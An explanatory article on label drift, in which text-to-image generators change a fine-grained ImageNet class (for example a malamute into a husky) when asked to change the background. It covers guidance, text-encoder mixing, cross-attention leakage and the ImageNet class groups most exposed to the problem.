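# When changing the background changes the class: label drift in generated test images for fine-grained ImageNet categories

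## What a generated test image is and where its label comes from

In tests of image classifiers, label drift occurs when a generated or edited image no longer shows the class named by its label. This can happen when researchers use a text-to-image model to generate a familiar animal or object in an unfamiliar scene from a written prompt. Sometimes changing the scene also changes the animal. A classifier that correctly names the new animal is then marked wrong because the label still names the old one. Anyone who attributes lower accuracy on these images to a weakness in the classifier therefore needs to know how many labels are still correct.

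### Testing a classifier on ImageNet

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one name from a fixed list. The standard list has 1,000 names and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014) describes the version in use since 2012, which has 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per class. Most researchers test on the validation set because the labels of the official test set are secret. They run the classifier on each photograph and report how often its top answer matches the label. This number, called top-1 accuracy, is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026). The best model in that paper's comparison, EVA-02, matched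 the original label on 91.3% of the photographs that show any ImageNet class.

The label of an ImageNet photograph began as a search query. ImageNet's builders entered a class name and its synonyms into several image search engines, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk voted on whether each result showed the class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, note that the workers could only confirm or reject the proposed label, without seeing alternatives such as similar classes.

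Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong differ widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found 5 errors, or 0.3%. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and estimated that about 12% of the labels were incorrect, including the 3.8% of photographs that show no ImageNet class. The two teams looked at different photographs, but much of the gap probably comes from how they posed the question. It is easier to say yes to "Is this a Siberian husky?" than to choose among several similar dogs, and the later team showed its annotators related classes side by side.

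### Fine-grained classes

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge chose its 1,000 classes so that none sits above another in WordNet, the hierarchy of English nouns from which the class names come. The list has no general "dog" class because that class would sit above every breed. It has individual breeds instead, and Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 of them. The organisers added many of these in 2012, when they replaced 90 older classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions.

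A fine-grained class differs from its neighbours only in small visual details. The Siberian husky, the malamute and the Eskimo dog are three examples. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) places all three in a group of six classes under the heading "husky". *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a report on an entry to the 2012 challenge, uses husky breeds to illustrate how little two classes may differ, and says that people without expert knowledge often struggle to tell dog breeds apart. Top-1 accuracy ignores this similarity, so it penalises the answer "malamute" for a Siberian husky exactly as much as the answer "minivan".

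### The same class in a new scene

Photographs of a class tend to have similar backgrounds. Huskies, for example, appear in snow more often than on beaches. This class–context correlation gives a classifier a shortcut, because the background can help it classify the image correctly even if it makes little use of the dog's features.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) gives an example with two of the breeds above. The classifier it examined separated malamutes from Siberian huskies partly by grass and the tops of human heads. When a picture of a person was pasted into the lower right corner of sixty images that the classifier had classified as Siberian huskies, the average score for "Siberian husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the score for "malamute". Adding a person does not change the dog's breed, so this is a real fault in the classifier.

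The validation photographs are poorly suited to exposing such faults because they come from the same kind of web search as the training photographs and share their biases. Testers therefore want a context edit, which changes the background, weather or place and is meant to leave the class unchanged. For the Siberian husky, *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (2023) lists uncommon backgrounds that ChatGPT suggested, including jungle canopies, caves and underwater scenes.

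Real photographs of such things are hard to find. ObjectNet, a test set of objects photographed under controlled conditions, needed 5,982 workers. Searching the web takes less labor, but *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) found that the results for unusual combinations often lack either the object or the scene. In principle, an image generator avoids both problems. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) filled the template "A [category] in the [background]" with 468 backgrounds, giving prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", and generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. With the test set's 113 classes, the template allows almost 53,000 pairs of class and background.

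The method takes each image's label directly from its prompt. Zhang and colleagues write that each image is "labeled with its prompt category C as ground truth". If the prompt asked for a backpack, any output other than "backpack" counts as an error. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dogs in different places, likewise takes the label from the animal slot of each prompt.

Other researchers start from a photograph and change only its surroundings. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a mask covers the object while a model called FLUX.1-Fill repaints everything else, once for each of four prompts. For photographs of birds, the prompts describe an ocean, a misty lake, a mountain landscape and a forest floor. The study used these images for training, but a tester can make test images the same way and keep the original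 photograph's label. The term "prompt label" means the class used as the correct answer, whether it comes from the prompt or the source photograph.

A generated picture gets its label much as an ImageNet photograph did, from words that someone wrote before seeing the picture. Human voters then checked every ImageNet photograph, though imperfectly, but this step is optional for generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues included it because generators sometimes produce pictures that do not match the category in the prompt.

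### When the dog changes with the snow

Suppose a tester prompts an image generator with "a malamute in the snow". The generator's training data included a great many pictures of huskies in snow, and it produces a picture of a Siberian husky. The prompt label is still "malamute", so when a good classifier correctly outputs "Siberian husky", the tester records an error.

This example is an illustration, but *Infinite-Story* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect. The prompt "a dog springing toward a frisbee" often yields a Welsh corgi, while "a dog on a porch swing with pillows" tends to yield a calmer animal such as a golden retriever. The paper attributes this to the generator's text encoder, where the surrounding words affect how "dog" is encoded. It gives no counts, and its prompts don't name a breed, so neither picture contradicts its prompt. The effect would have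 to be stronger for the scene to override a breed named in the prompt.

A context edit can therefore have several outcomes. In the simplest, the edit works and the dog in the snow is still a malamute like those in ImageNet, so a wrong answer is the classifier's error.

Generated images can also show composition shift, where the label stays correct but the mix of things under it changes. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that the plates in ImageNet usually hold food, whereas almost all the plates that Stable Diffusion draws are empty. The label "plate" is still correct, but a classifier that has mostly seen full plates may do badly on empty ones whatever the background. More recent generators can also change the mix without making the label wrong. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) reports that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image draws orange cats more often when the prompt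 describes a gentle, docile cat than when it describes an aggressive, hissing one, although none of the prompts mentions a colour.

Label drift makes an image's label false, as in the malamute example. An image with this problem is called an out-of-class (OOC) image. The scene is not always the cause. In *Human-Guided Image Generation for Expanding Small-Scale Training Image Datasets* (2024), a user generated 200 images for each class with default prompts and found tigers among them, although the original photographs contained none. Most of the tigers were in the class "Bengal", a breed of domestic cat, so the ambiguous name was probably the cause. A Siberian husky among malamutes is harder to spot than a tiger among house cats.

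Whether a changed animal counts as composition shift or label drift depends on the list of classes as much as on the picture. A label of "dog" would stay true if a malamute turned into a husky, but ImageNet has a separate class for each breed, so the same change makes the label false. With classes this fine-grained, a small change in the muzzle or coat can move the animal into another class. Some pictures are also borderline. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that includes pictures with varying amounts of snow, gives human labellers a middle option, "partly class", for pictures that seem to fit the given class when the labeller is not very sure.

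Vendrow and colleagues use the broader term "confounding shift" for any unintended change that accompanies the intended one and could itself explain a drop in accuracy. Examples include composition shift, label drift, and a change in camera angle or zoom, which alters the view of the object but not the object itself.

If label drift leaves a picture of a husky labelled "malamute", a classifier loses a point for recognising the husky. It gains one for answering "malamute", whether it mistakes the breed or responds to something in the background. A low score on drifted pictures is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is bad, and a high score doesn't show that it is good.

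Few testers can look at tens of thousands of pictures, so many check them with another model, usually CLIP. CLIP converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers in one shared space, where a picture and a caption that fit each other end up close together. Their closeness serves as a matching score. Vendrow and colleagues, for example, compare each generated picture with the caption "a photo of a" plus the class name, and discard the picture if the score is too low. A rule that removes pictures judged not to show their prompt label is an out-of-class filter. CLIP can also act as a classifier by choosing the class whose caption fits best, and Zhang and colleagues test it this way.

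### The husky and the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports a classifier experiment involving huskies and snow that is easy to confuse with the problem described here.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would notice that it relied on the wrong thing. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network) to tell the two animals apart. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

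They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduces. LIME marks the patches of a picture that counted most towards the output. After seeing these explanations, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The size of the effect is uncertain because the group was small and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The experiment also measures only how well people detect a planted fault,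 not how often ordinary classifiers depend on snow.

In that experiment the pictures were photographs and their labels were correct. The classifier got the husky in the snow wrong because it had learned to associate snow with wolves. In the malamute case, the generator associates snow with huskies and has already drawn one by the time the classifier receives the image. The classifier may ignore the snow entirely, judge the dog by its face and coat, and still be marked wrong. Both cases look the same in a table of results, as a dog in snow with an output that differs from the label. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the picture and know the breeds.

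## Why a generator changes the breed when the scene changes

A text-to-image generator learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. When a caption leaves a detail open, the generator tends to fill it in with each possibility about as often as it appears in training pictures with similar captions. "A dog in the snow" doesn't specify the breed, so breeds that people often photograph in snow appear more often than they would for "a dog".

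### Counting the dogs in the snow

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose that 5% of all dog pictures show huskies, and that snow appears in 40% of husky pictures but only 4% of other dog pictures. Out of 1,000 dog pictures, 50 show huskies, 20 of them with snow, and 950 show other dogs, 38 of them with snow. Huskies therefore make up 20 of the 58 pictures with snow, or about 34%. Adding "snow" to a prompt that names no breed has raised the husky's share from 5% to 34%.

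By Bayes' rule, a breed's share of the dog pictures with snow is proportional to p(breed) × p(snow | breed), or how common the breed is times how often its pictures have snow. The increase comes entirely from the gap between 40% and 4%. If every breed had snow in the same fraction of its pictures, huskies would still make up 5% of the dog pictures with snow.

None of the works discussed here gives real counts for dog breeds. *DOS* (2025) gives a few for other animals, taken from the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection of the kind used to train generators. Crabs and octopuses share a typical background, and 0.914% of the captions that mention either animal mention both. For giraffes and dolphins, which don't share one, the figure is 0.029%, about thirty times lower. Two pairs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a generator may have seen few examples of animals from different habitats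 together.

The invented example also assumes that people caption a picture of a husky with the word "dog". Many would write "husky" instead, which would lower the husky's share of the pictures captioned "a dog in the snow".

### How guidance sharpens the effect

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, often about 50, with a neural network estimating what to remove at each step. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) notes that sampling this way with the prompt as the only input tends to produce incoherent pictures that follow the prompt poorly, which is why almost all modern generators add a technique called classifier-free guidance.

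With guidance, the network makes two estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = unprompted estimate + w × (prompted estimate − unprompted estimate)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the sampler uses the prompted estimate as it is, and above 1 it overshoots that estimate in the prompt's direction. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists default scales of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

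In an idealised account, guidance draws each picture with probability proportional to p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w. For breeds, this becomes p(breed) × p(snow | breed)^w. With w = 2, the husky's weight in the invented example is 0.05 × 0.40², or 0.008, and the weight of all other dogs is 0.95 × 0.04², or 0.00152, so the husky's share is about 84%. At w = 3 it is 98%, because each additional unit of w multiplies the husky's odds by ten.

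Huskies are still a minority of the dogs in snow at w = 1, but guidance increases their share because the prompt has made them more common than they are in unprompted samples. The common description of guidance as amplifying the majority covers only a special case.

Kim and colleagues observed this with people instead of dogs. They wrote four prompts for each of 25 occupations and compared the share of women generated at low and high guidance scales. On FLUX.2, a higher scale increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of the cases where that majority was male, but in only 39.6% of the cases where it was female. They attribute this difference to the model generating more women than men when it has no prompt. Guidance raised the share of women only where that share already exceeded about 63%.

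In the main test, with 33 occupations, the share of women on FLUX.2 varied by 15.9 percentage points on average as the guidance scale went from 1 to 5. This is good evidence that the guidance scale alone can change what kind of subject a generator draws. None of these works includes the same measurement for breeds.

### Where the idealised form fails

The 84% figure indicates the direction of the effect rather than its likely size, partly because the formula properly applies to whole pictures and the worked example applies it to breeds. If a finished picture shows a beagle in deep snow, the words "in the snow" fit it just as well as they would fit a picture of a husky in deep snow. Raising that fit to a higher power therefore favours neither dog, and the husky's share would stay at 34% for any w. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that if the fit between picture and prompt is distributed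 in the same way in two groups, the idealised form preserves the ratio between the groups at every scale.

A breed can only serve as a clue to snow while the picture is too noisy to show the snow itself. Bradley and Nakkiran construct a simple case with the same structure, in which the data form two clusters and the prompt selects one. Raising the probabilities to a power changes almost nothing when the clusters are far apart, but it does make a difference once enough noise has blurred them together. Any sharpening of the breed would therefore have to happen early in generation.

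How much of this sharpening can happen in the early steps is unclear. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), the network's first guess at the final picture already contains the overall layout and the main colours. If white ground appears that soon, a husky-like outline adds little further evidence of snow, and the sharpening would be weaker than the breed formula implies. But Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, show that a constant guidance scale gives far more weight to the noisy early steps than to the later ones.

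The other problem is that guidance does not sample from the idealised distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran prove this with an example that can be solved exactly, in which the unprompted data have a variance of 2 and the prompted data a variance of 1. At a guidance scale of 3, the idealised distribution has a variance of 0.5. Two standard sampling methods concentrate the results more, with a variance of about 0.39 for DDPM and 0.25 for DDIM.

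Jiang and Ma show that the exact distribution for deterministic samplers is the idealised form multiplied by a correction, exp(−½ w(w − 1) D). D adds up the squared difference between the prompted and unprompted directions along the path from noise to picture, weighted by the noise rate. The correction makes a picture less likely if its path ran through regions where the two directions differed strongly. Whether that would favour the husky or the beagle depends on the generator, and nobody has worked it out for a case like this one.

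### When the prompt names the breed

Most test prompts name the class. If every training caption were correct and the generator had learned perfectly, "a malamute in the snow" would produce only malamutes, even if few snowy training pictures showed them. When such a prompt produces another breed, either some captions were wrong or the generator did not fully learn what the name means.

The captions themselves may be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the web has ten husky pictures for every malamute picture, and that people caption 2% of the huskies "malamute". Then there are 20 mislabeled huskies for every 100 real malamutes, so 17% of the pictures captioned "malamute" show a husky. If huskies appear in snow twice as often as malamutes, that share rises to 29% among the snowy pictures. If the two breeds appear in snow equally often, it stays at 17%. Both are sled dogs, so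 the popularity of huskies may matter more than the snow. A change of scene has more effect on two similar breeds that live in different places. This is all conjecture, since these works contain no count of captions that name the wrong breed.

Generators also have trouble with rare names, because a model trained on few examples of a name has to fall back on something more general. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Objects*, found indirect evidence of this with aircraft, where a Boeing 747-400 differs from a 747-300 by a slightly longer wing with a winglet. They trained a classifier on five real photographs per class, then added pictures from a Stable Diffusion model that had no extra training on these classes. Accuracy fell from 39.6% to 35.5% on the aircraft but rose from 83.2% to 87.3% on a set of cat and dog breeds, likely because the generator had learned the pets much better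 than the planes. The experiment didn't check which aircraft the generated pictures showed, so flaws other than a wrong variant may have contributed to the drop.

When a name is ambiguous, the scene can lead the generator to the wrong meaning. In *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025), the prompt "bats fly around a baseball stadium" produces baseball bats, and a prompt for a zebra standing next to a city bus station produces a zebra crossing. Both examples depend on a word with two unrelated meanings, whereas "malamute" has only one.

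### Mixing in the text encoder

Before the generator starts making the image, a text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each embedding also depends on the other words in the prompt, which is necessary for capturing the meaning of a sentence but can also attach information to the wrong word.

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog", using 17 animals. Only 12% of the pictures showed both animals properly. About 20% contained a blend of the two, 46% showed only the animal named first, and 20% showed only the second. When the researchers swapped the order of the names, the advantage moved to the other animal. They trace this to the encoder, in which each word takes in information only from the words before it. The embedding of "dog" therefore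 contains some information about "cat", but not the other way round.

The paper doesn't discuss how this affects test prompts. In "a malamute in the snow", the breed comes before the scene, so with this kind of encoder the embedding of "malamute" can't contain information about the snow. The word "snow" could still affect the dog through the markers that follow the text. When Chen and colleagues blanked out the embeddings of all the prompt's words, the animals still appeared, because these markers contained information from the whole prompt.

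FLUX, a more recent family of generators, mainly uses an encoder called T5, in which words can influence the embeddings of words both before and after them. "Snow" can therefore alter "malamute" whatever the word order. Kaplan and colleagues tested how often words alter each other. They encoded a full prompt, kept the embedding of one word or phrase, replaced all the others with blanks, and generated a picture from the result. For "a pool by a table", the embedding of "pool" alone produced a pool table. Across 15,950 pairs of items from ordinary prompts, the picture generated from one item's embedding showed traces of the other in 10.7% of cases. Earlier items influenced later ones about as often as the reverse.

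That rate doesn't carry over to breeds, because a vision-language model judged the pictures by whether the other item appeared in them, for example whether a lake appeared in the picture for "reflection". This check would have missed a malamute that had turned into a husky.

The same researchers also showed that mixing can cause errors, which is stronger evidence than finding traces. They collected 110 prompts in which a generator had chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. In 93% of them, the word's embedding already carried the wrong meaning. They then replaced the word's embedding with one made by encoding only the word and its modifiers. The share of prompts with errors fell from 79% to 20% on FLUX-dev and from 94% to 14% on FLUX-schnell, a faster version. The starting rates are high because the team chose prompts that had already produced errors, so they don't measure how common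 the problem is. The repair didn't change the part of the generator that draws, so for these prompts much of the fault lay in the encoder.

### Cross-attention leakage

The embeddings influence the picture through cross-attention. At each step, the drawing network divides the unfinished picture into patches. For each patch, it gives every word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes the embeddings in those proportions. Ideally "malamute" would have the most weight in the patches that contain the dog and "snow" in the patches around it, but nothing in the mechanism enforces this. If "snow" also gets a high weight on the dog, which is called cross-attention leakage, features that go with snow could end up in the dog's coat or face.

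In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) added up the weights into one heat map per word for Stable Diffusion 2.0. In one test, they kept the layout fixed and varied the shovel's adjective in the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". When they replaced "rusty" with "wooden", the shed turned wooden as well. Label drift would require the reverse effect, where words describing the scene change the object, and they did not test that.

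They also found that similar things are harder to keep apart. From 1,000 prompts with two nouns, the generator drew both things correctly 52% of the time if they belonged to the same category, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and 61% of the time otherwise. The heat maps of two similar things overlapped about twice as much. Accuracy was between 10% and 36% where the overlap was high, and more than 70% where it was low. This fits the idea of leakage, but the overlap might be a result of a muddled picture rather than its cause. Test prompts also usually name only one animal, so the husky would have to come from the association with snow, not from a second noun.

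The evidence therefore supports each step of this explanation separately. Words influence patches beyond the object they name, and similar objects blend. But it is still a conjecture that the word "snow" turns one dog breed into another through cross-attention.

### Prompts that contradict the training data

*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, by Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), is the most direct study of scenes and objects that don't usually go together. They observe that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces an image with water and "a polar bear" one with snow, though neither prompt mentions a background. They call a conflict between a prompt and such an association a contextual contradiction. For example, the generator associates butterflies with flowers, so the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower.

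In that example, the image keeps the butterfly but loses the hive. This is less harmful when testing a classifier, because the label is still correct even though the context edit failed. With label drift, the new scene would appear but the label would no longer be correct. Most of the paper's examples lose the scene, an action or an attribute instead, so its scores can't be read as rates of label drift.

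Its explanation of when errors arise does apply to both outcomes. The generator sets the layout and large shapes in the early steps and the details later, and it can't revise an early decision. With the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the first steps produce a night sky with a moon, which later steps can't remove even though the prompt says "midday". Starting with a prompt for a dog and a bird at midday and switching to the real prompt later produced a wolf and a bat in daylight.

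Their method, Stage-Aware Prompting, automates such switches. A language model, GPT-4o, checks the prompt for contradictions and writes up to three prompts for successive stages. For "a fox in a nursery", a worked example in its instructions, the generator starts with a dog in a nursery, then switches to a Shiba Inu at step 4 and a fox at step 7. The nursery and the rough outline stay the same while the animal changes species.

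If the switch works as described, the generator sets the dog's breed after the scene is in place. The snow could then affect the breed even if the text encoder and cross-attention kept every word separate, because the network fits the dog to the unfinished picture around it. This is an inference because the study didn't test breeds, and the step numbers come from the instructions to GPT-4o, not from measuring when breeds emerge.

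The researchers used GPT-4o to score how well each picture matched its prompt, on a scale from 20 to 100. Whoops! contains 500 prompts that defy common sense, Whoops-Hard contains 100 difficult prompts from that set, and ContraBench contains 40 new ones.

| Test set | Stable Diffusion 3 | With staged prompts | FLUX.1-dev | With staged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops! | 82.6 | 85.9 | 78.9 | 85.1 |
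| Whoops-Hard | 55.7 | 64.4 | 44.3 | 62.1 |
| ContraBench | 57.5 | 65.3 | 57.2 | 66.2 |

GPT-4o both wrote the staged prompts and graded the pictures, so the gains warrant some caution, but two checks make them more credible. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller language model, also improved FLUX on all three sets, though by less. When 61 people compared FLUX pictures made with and without the method, they chose the staged version as the better match 81% of the time. On simple prompts without contradictions, the method made almost no difference (93.1 against 93.5).

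Even with the method, images for the hard prompts score only 62, or about 3 on the original five-point scale. That grade is for images that show the main subjects but have important attributes or actions missing or wrong. Huberman and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the remaining failures to a badly chosen substitute and a third to things the generator can't draw.

### Training pictures with shuffled backgrounds

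Some people who generate pictures to train classifiers have tried to break the same link between class and background. Yang and colleagues tried this for fine-grained classes. They first used a captioning model to describe the background and pose in each real photograph, calling the subject only "an aircraft" or "a bird". They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captions that stated class, background and pose separately, and generated new pictures of each class using background and pose pairs from all classes in the dataset.

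In the invented dog example, this means giving every breed the same chance of snow. Huskies would then return to 5% of the snowy dogs, and guidance couldn't raise that share, because a ratio of one raised to any power is still one.

In a test on aircraft with ten real photographs per class, the classifier reached 73.8% accuracy when backgrounds were shuffled across classes and 64.4% when each class kept its own. Part of the gain comes from variety. A hundred backgrounds and poses invented by a GPT model gave 72.1%, while ten generic descriptions, which broke the link between class and background but offered little variety, gave 66.5%. The last result suggests that breaking the link helps by itself, though less than variety does.

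The result is also indirect evidence that label drift wasn't severe with this fine-tuned generator. If the new backgrounds had often turned one aircraft into another, the training labels would have been wrong and accuracy should have fallen, but it rose. Aircraft may be an easy case, because different models of airliner appear against similar runways and skies. The researchers say their approach remains difficult on ImageNet, because classes there depend on their context.

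Others rely less on the class name. *Salient Concept-Aware Generative Data Augmentation* (2025) sometimes replaces a name such as "bulldog" with "dog" in the prompt and supplies the breed through a real photograph. It then discards pictures in the lowest 10% for agreement with either the prompt or the photograph. Because the cutoff is a fixed fraction, it removes too many pictures when few have drifted and too few when many have. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* goes further by repainting only the background and leaving the object as it was. Testers can also generate the whole picture but strengthen the class in the prompt, by replacing its name with a learned token or giving the class word more weight.

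### Whether newer generators have reduced the problem

Current generators probably produce fewer obvious mismatches between prompt and picture than older ones did. Huberman and colleagues built their harder test sets because current generators already handle many of the Whoops! prompts. But progress has been uneven. FLUX.1, which they rate above Stable Diffusion 3 for visual quality, scored 11 points below it on the hard prompts. Kaplan and colleagues tested Nano-Banana, a closed model from Google, and still found scenes that changed the meaning of a word in the prompt.

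Better prompt-following helps least with details the prompt doesn't specify. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the share of women in pictures of an occupation differed from one half, averaged over occupations, by up to 32.5 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43.0 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 44.3 on FLUX.2. The newer generators thus varied gender less within occupations, although the comparison is inexact because the three models' guidance scales differed. If breeds behave similarly, a newer generator would draw "a dog in the snow" as a husky at least as often as an older one.

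Two studies from 2026 come close to the experiment that would answer this question. *ContextBias* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 3.5, SDXL, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image to generate people with a given occupation in no particular scene, a related scene and an unrelated scene, and examines attributes such as age and body type. *Stranger Things* (November 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate test images of objects without the objects that usually appear around them, and checks each scene for consistency. It covers 80 everyday categories, with a single category for all dogs, and leaves fine-grained classes to future work.

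A prompt that names a well-known breed probably produces that breed more reliably than it did in 2022, but no study here has measured how often a named breed changes with the scene, on old generators or new ones. The usual scores for prompt-following wouldn't reveal these changes either, since a judge that checks for a dog in the snow will accept a husky even when the prompt named another breed.

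## Which ImageNet classes are most exposed, and who can tell them apart

Label drift is most likely when two classes look alike, usually appear in different scenes, and differ in a detail that the scene can change. The timber wolf and the white wolf meet all three conditions. Both are grey wolves, they differ mainly in coat colour, and white wolves live in the Arctic. A generator that makes a timber wolf too pale in the snow has in effect drawn a white wolf.

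Many pairs meet only some of these conditions. The kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees are both large white dogs that guard livestock, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine et al., 2022) counts confusing them as only a minor mistake. But people photograph both breeds in similar places, so a new background is unlikely to make a generator replace one with the other.

### Groups at risk

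The entries in this table are predictions, based on how the animals and vehicles look and where people usually photograph them.

| ImageNet classes | Details that separate them | Likely drift |
|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky, malamute, Eskimo dog | Build, width of the head, eye colour | Snow: towards the husky, but weakly |
| Timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf, coyote | Coat colour, size, width of the muzzle | Snow: white wolf. Desert: coyote |
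| Red fox, Arctic fox, kit fox, grey fox | Coat colour, size of the ears | Snow: Arctic fox. Desert: kit fox |
| Brown bear, American black bear, ice bear (polar bear) | Coat colour, shoulder hump, profile of the face | Sea ice: ice bear. Salmon river: brown bear |
| Ptarmigan, ruffed grouse, black grouse, prairie chicken | Plumage, shape of the tail, feathers on the toes | Snow: ptarmigan. Grassland: prairie chicken |
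| Hare, wood rabbit, Angora rabbit | Length of the ears, legs and coat | Open field or snow: hare. Living room: Angora |
| Common newt, eft (a young newt living on land) | Skin texture, colour, tail fin | Pond: newt. Forest floor: eft |
| Water snake, garter snake, sea snake | Bands or stripes, flattened tail | River: water snake. Lawn: garter snake. Reef: sea snake |
| Weasel, mink, polecat, black-footed ferret | Size, face mask, colour of the belly | Riverbank: mink. Living room: domestic ferret |
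| Minivan, ambulance, police van, moving van | Markings, lights, shape of the body | Hospital entrance: ambulance |
| Pickup, tow truck, garbage truck, snowplow | Attached equipment | Snowy road: snowplow |

A snowy background only weakly favours one sled dog breed over another, because all three often appear in snow. If one breed turns into another, the effect on a classifier's score depends on the scoring rule. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) treat "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky" as the same class, because most of the photographs labelled "Eskimo dog" show huskies. Vasudevan and colleagues accept "Eskimo dog" as an answer for a husky or a malamute, but not necessarily the reverse. Under both rules, if a malamute has become a husky, a classifier that correctly answers "Siberian husky" is still marked wrong.

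With vehicles, the scene may add equipment rather than change the whole object. A pickup on a snowy road might gain a plough blade, which would arguably make it both a pickup and a snowplow. The prompt label would still be true, so the fair solution is to accept either answer. Photographs have the same problem. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 33.3% of the validation set.

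No table of this kind can be complete. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the 378 remaining mistakes of a large classifier on 20,000 photographs and found that most confused pairs occurred only once or twice. The two most common, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri (both lemurs), occurred five times each. A generator may confuse different pairs than a classifier does, but these results suggest that similar-looking classes are spread widely across the list.

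### Animals that turn white in winter

Some animals should look different in snow. Ptarmigan, Arctic foxes and some hares turn white in winter, and so do northern weasels, according to a dictionary definition that Kisel and colleagues quote in their 2024 study of ImageNet's flaws. If a generator draws a white weasel in snow, the label is still correct, so the change of coat is a composition shift, not label drift.

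A checker who expects a brown weasel could wrongly discard this picture. Accepting every slender white animal would also be a mistake, because domestic ferrets can be albino, so the checker has to look at the animal's shape as well as its colour.

Brown bears stay brown all year, so a white bear labelled "brown bear" is probably label drift. Hares are more complicated because ImageNet has a single class for them. Snowshoe hares turn white and most European hares don't, so adding snow to the background could change the species shown without making the label false.

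An Arctic fox in a summer meadow should have a brownish coat, which makes it harder to tell from other foxes. A white one would be easier to recognise but wrong for the season. A tester could find out whether the coat or the background causes a classifier's errors by trying it on real photographs of Arctic foxes in both coats.

### How often ImageNet's animal labels are wrong

The most thorough check of the wild animal labels is Luccioni and Rolnick's *Bugs in the Data* (2022). Twenty specialists, each with at least graduate-level education in the relevant field, examined all 13,450 validation photographs in 269 classes. They judged 12.3% of the labels wrong, with rates of 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. In five classes, they judged more than 90% of the labels wrong.

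Several of the classes with the highest label error rates belong to the groups in the table above. The rate was 98% for the black-footed ferret and 92% for the kit fox. Most of the "kit foxes" were young foxes of other species, because "kit" also means a young fox. A tester who compares generated kit foxes with these photographs would be using a baseline in which most of the labels are wrong.

The black-footed ferret is endangered and rarely seen, and almost all the photographs in its ImageNet class show domestic ferrets inside houses. Luccioni and Rolnick think the image search returned the more common animal and inexperienced annotators approved it. A generator that has learned little about a rare name could also substitute a more common animal, especially if the prompt asks for a living room.

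In the 2024 study by Kisel and colleagues, an expert relabelled the validation photographs of four classes from the weasel family. The original labels were correct for 44% of the weasel photographs, 68% of the mink, 32% of the polecat and 2% of the black-footed ferret. The remaining labels were not all clear errors, because in 30% of the photographs labelled "mink" the expert couldn't identify the animal with certainty, for example because it was too far away.

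Neither study covers dog breeds, but duplicate photographs give some indirect evidence of labeling errors among them. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation photographs also appear in the training set, each under a different label. Many of these label pairs are similar classes, such as two dog breeds, so at least one label in each pair is probably wrong. This doesn't give an error rate for dogs, because ImageNet's builders had apparently removed duplicates within each class, leaving only those with conflicting labels.

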